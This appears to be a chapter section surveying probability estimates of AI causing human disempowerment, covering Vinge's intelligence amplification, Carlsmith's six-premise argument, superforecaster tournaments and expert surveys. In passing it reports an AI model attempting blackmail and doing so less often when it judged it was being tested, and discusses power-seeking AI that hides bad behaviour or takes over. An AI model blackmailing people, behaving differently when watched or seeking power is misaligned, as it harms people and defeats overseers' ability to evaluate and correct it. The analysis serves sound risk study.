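Vinge hoped that people might become the superhuman minds themselves. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Amplification was already under way in 1993, though few people recognised it as a route to superhuman intelligence. For example, he thought a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get a perfect score on any written intelligence test.

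Many of his suggestions were modest, such as computer networks that made teams more effective and decision software that took guidance from its users as well as advising them. He also proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. At one such tournament in 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. If other kinds of work go the same way, people with AI tools will lead only for a while, and improving the tools will help end their lead.

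Connecting computers directly to the brain might keep people involved for longer. Vinge thought a link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast number of electrodes with extreme precision. He suggested it might be easier to let the brain grow around the connection, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. But a faster connection would not necessarily make anyone think faster, because people can already read more in a day than they can think through.

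Vinge had expected intelligence amplification to be clearly safer than AI, and was disappointed to find that it wasn't. The augmented elite he feared seems most likely to emerge if augmentation requires operations that only a few people can afford. Cheap tools spread more widely, as smartphones did, and someone who falls behind can buy one later. Augmented people would at least start with motives that others understand, but that doesn't guarantee safety, since dictators have had such motives too.

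Timing is the bigger obstacle. A child born with an enhanced brain would need about twenty-five years to become a scientist, and doctors would first have to show the procedure was safe, while AI companies release better models every few months. Biological enhancement could therefore put augmented humans in the lead only if superintelligence is several decades away, or if people delay it that long.

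## How likely experts and forecasters think it is

Very few careful estimates of the probability of human defeat are close to 100%, as they should be if defeat were inevitable. Probably the best-known detailed estimate, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), was initially about 5%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. The systems also make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Carlsmith published their final figures, from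 May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
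| 4. Some systems will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This will go so far that almost all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The sixth premise is mostly about whether disempowerment would be bad, so it has little to do with how likely defeat is. Without it, his original estimate would be 5.4%.

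Some of Carlsmith's doubt was about whether anyone could build such systems by 2070, or would want to. AI has improved quickly since 2021, and companies already sell agents that make plans. But if the first two premises were certain and his other figures stayed the same, his overall estimate would still be about 10%. To be nearly certain of defeat, someone would also have to be nearly certain that developers will fail to make AI safe and that people will fail to contain it.

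Carlsmith was unsure about both. He thought that training hard against any power-seeking that developers observed might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems before release. He thought an AI might pretend to be safe, but called this "a fairly specific behavior". Later evidence is a little less comforting, because Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail much less often when it wrote that it was in a test. Carlsmith also expected smaller incidents to warn people before AI did a trillion dollars of damage. But he thought some developers would be reckless and others would feel they had to keep up.

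The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises of the argument. Their estimates imply a 42% chance that all three are true, while his imply 21%. But if those premises are true, their estimates imply only about a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment, while his imply 26%. They disagree almost entirely about whether people could contain AI that had begun to seek power.

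### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, while their estimate for all six together was 1%. Some of this gap may result from multiplying medians, since the median answer to each question can come from a different person. But critics think that splitting a claim into many steps tends to lower the overall estimate.

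Carlsmith accepts that splitting the argument into premises can make the estimate too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore regards his total as a lower bound. To check that his figures were consistent, he also restated the argument with fewer premises, and as a case for things going well. He replies to critics that a single overall guess can hide how many things must go wrong.

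Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, used only three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His total is higher than Carlsmith's mainly because he gave 95% to something like the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build, while Carlsmith gave that claim 40%. Using fewer steps made less difference.

Soares also thinks it may be more natural to see many routes to disaster than one long path. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, saying that the report treats the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

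A forecaster's estimate can depend heavily on whether they list the steps that lead to disaster or the things that must go right to avoid it. Suppose someone lists five steps that lead to disaster and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of disaster is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. If they instead list five things that must all go right, such as researchers finding a way to control AI and every leading company using it, and give each an 80% chance on the same basis, the chance of disaster is 67%. Carlsmith lists steps that lead to disaster, which suits his question because it is about one kind of disaster before a fixed date. A list of things that must go right is better for judging whether humanity will be safe in the long run.

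A commenter in the discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* noted that a 5% estimate means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Whether it is too much depends on one's starting assumptions. Someone who thinks that building smarter agents is dangerous by default will want strong evidence of safety. Carlsmith partly shares that view, but he also felt that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. He added that the people he talks to most about AI tend to worry about it.

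### What AI researchers say

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 researchers who had published in any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. Each answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
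| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause a disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than a disaster from AI advances in general. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so no respondent gave contradictory answers, but the group's answers are inconsistent. The more specific wording probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

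AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses another study in which wording had a far larger effect. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean a probability that small, and knows of only one study that found the effect. Still, the effect is a good reason not to care much about the difference between 5% and 10%.

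The low response rate is less of a problem than it looks, because the invitation did not mention risk and the researchers who had thought least about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), concludes that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning more might raise their estimates, but perhaps not by much, since AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or only somewhat higher figures.

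*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%, so at most about one researcher in twenty put the risk above 70%. These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

More recent surveys have polled people already interested in the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50% on a version of the first question. The organisers had added a note about AI developing "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100,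 so the typical respondent thought humanity would probably avoid both. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Kauk asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doesn't regard these answers as independent judgment because the models' training data probably included the human surveys, so the models' agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

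### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median forecasts for the end of the century:

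| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They had hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would produce agreement, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups still disagreed widely about most risks. One participant later wrote that in his part of the tournament "barely any arguing happened", so their continued disagreement may be weak evidence about whether argument can change people's minds.

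In 2023 the institute tried again, this time having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spend eight weeks on the question. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Lack of time to consider the other side's case is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

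The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe of the same size, and had the panel consider two possible speeds of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for the experts:

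| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario nearly assumes that people build superintelligence within four years, yet the typical expert still expected no AI catastrophe this century. This is evidence against inevitability in the conditional sense, but it isn't decisive, because the question was about deaths and an AI could take power permanently while killing far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

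The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Among those who doubted that a catastrophe would reach the threshold, some expected earlier disasters to make governments act. Low forecasts may therefore partly reflect an expectation that prevention will succeed, so someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance could still consider it inevitable in the tendency sense.

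Opinion polls measure concern rather than probability. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. Many of them may still think it unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. When the institute asked members of the public for a forecast, they gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%.

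### From under 1% to over 90%

Individual estimates vary even more than the medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, 50% for Holden Karnofsky and 20% for Yoshua Bengio. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave 10–20%, and Yann LeCun gave less than 0.01%. Only Yampolskiy's and Yudkowsky's figures come close to "inevitable", and even Yudkowsky, who calls for a worldwide halt, does not think defeat is absolutely inevitable.

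Some of the variation comes from counting different outcomes. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 22% chance of an AI takeover. The worried group's 20% in the 2023 collaboration was for existential catastrophe, defined as an event that causes extinction or holds the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. That definition excludes many takeovers, such as one in which an AI rules but the population and economy stay above those limits.

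Forecasts of the risk also depend on the period they cover. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. If AGI arrives in 2050, a forecast to 2070 covers 20 years of danger, and one to 2100 covers 50.

People who mean the same outcome by the same date can still disagree greatly because they reason from different premises. Koçak and colleagues analyzed podcast interviews and found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements about existential risk were over causes and forecasts, 19% were over present facts, and 11% were over values.

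LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks new techniques will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, and that people would get no second chance.

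Estimates of the risk depend heavily on whether people could recover from AI failures. Suppose advanced AI has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure. If every such failure is fatal to humanity, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If people can recover from 99 failures in every 100, the yearly risk falls to 0.05% and the risk over a century to about 5%. Two people who agree on how often AI will fail could therefore give estimates as far apart as Yudkowsky's and Carlsmith's because they disagree about recovery.

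### Forecasts without a track record

Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human defeat against a track record, as they can with weather forecasts. A weather forecaster can look back over hundreds of days given a 70% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. If humanity is still in charge in 2100, people who gave defeat a 1% chance and people who gave it 50% could both say they were right. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that were resolved within a year or two, which is one reason Carlsmith did not move far towards their figures.

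Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to distrust their low estimates of danger, because the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument expected powerful AI sooner than he did and still thought people would contain it.

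The estimates show that many people who work on AI take the danger seriously. They also show that more evidence would help most on whether AI will hide bad behaviour and whether people can recover from its failures. They do not establish how large the risk is. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none, and the wide spread of estimates since then fits that conclusion.

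People can decide whether to take precautions without an exact figure. Even the sceptics' 0.12%, one of the lowest group estimates, is 400 times the three-in-a-million limit that Arthur Compton set for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.
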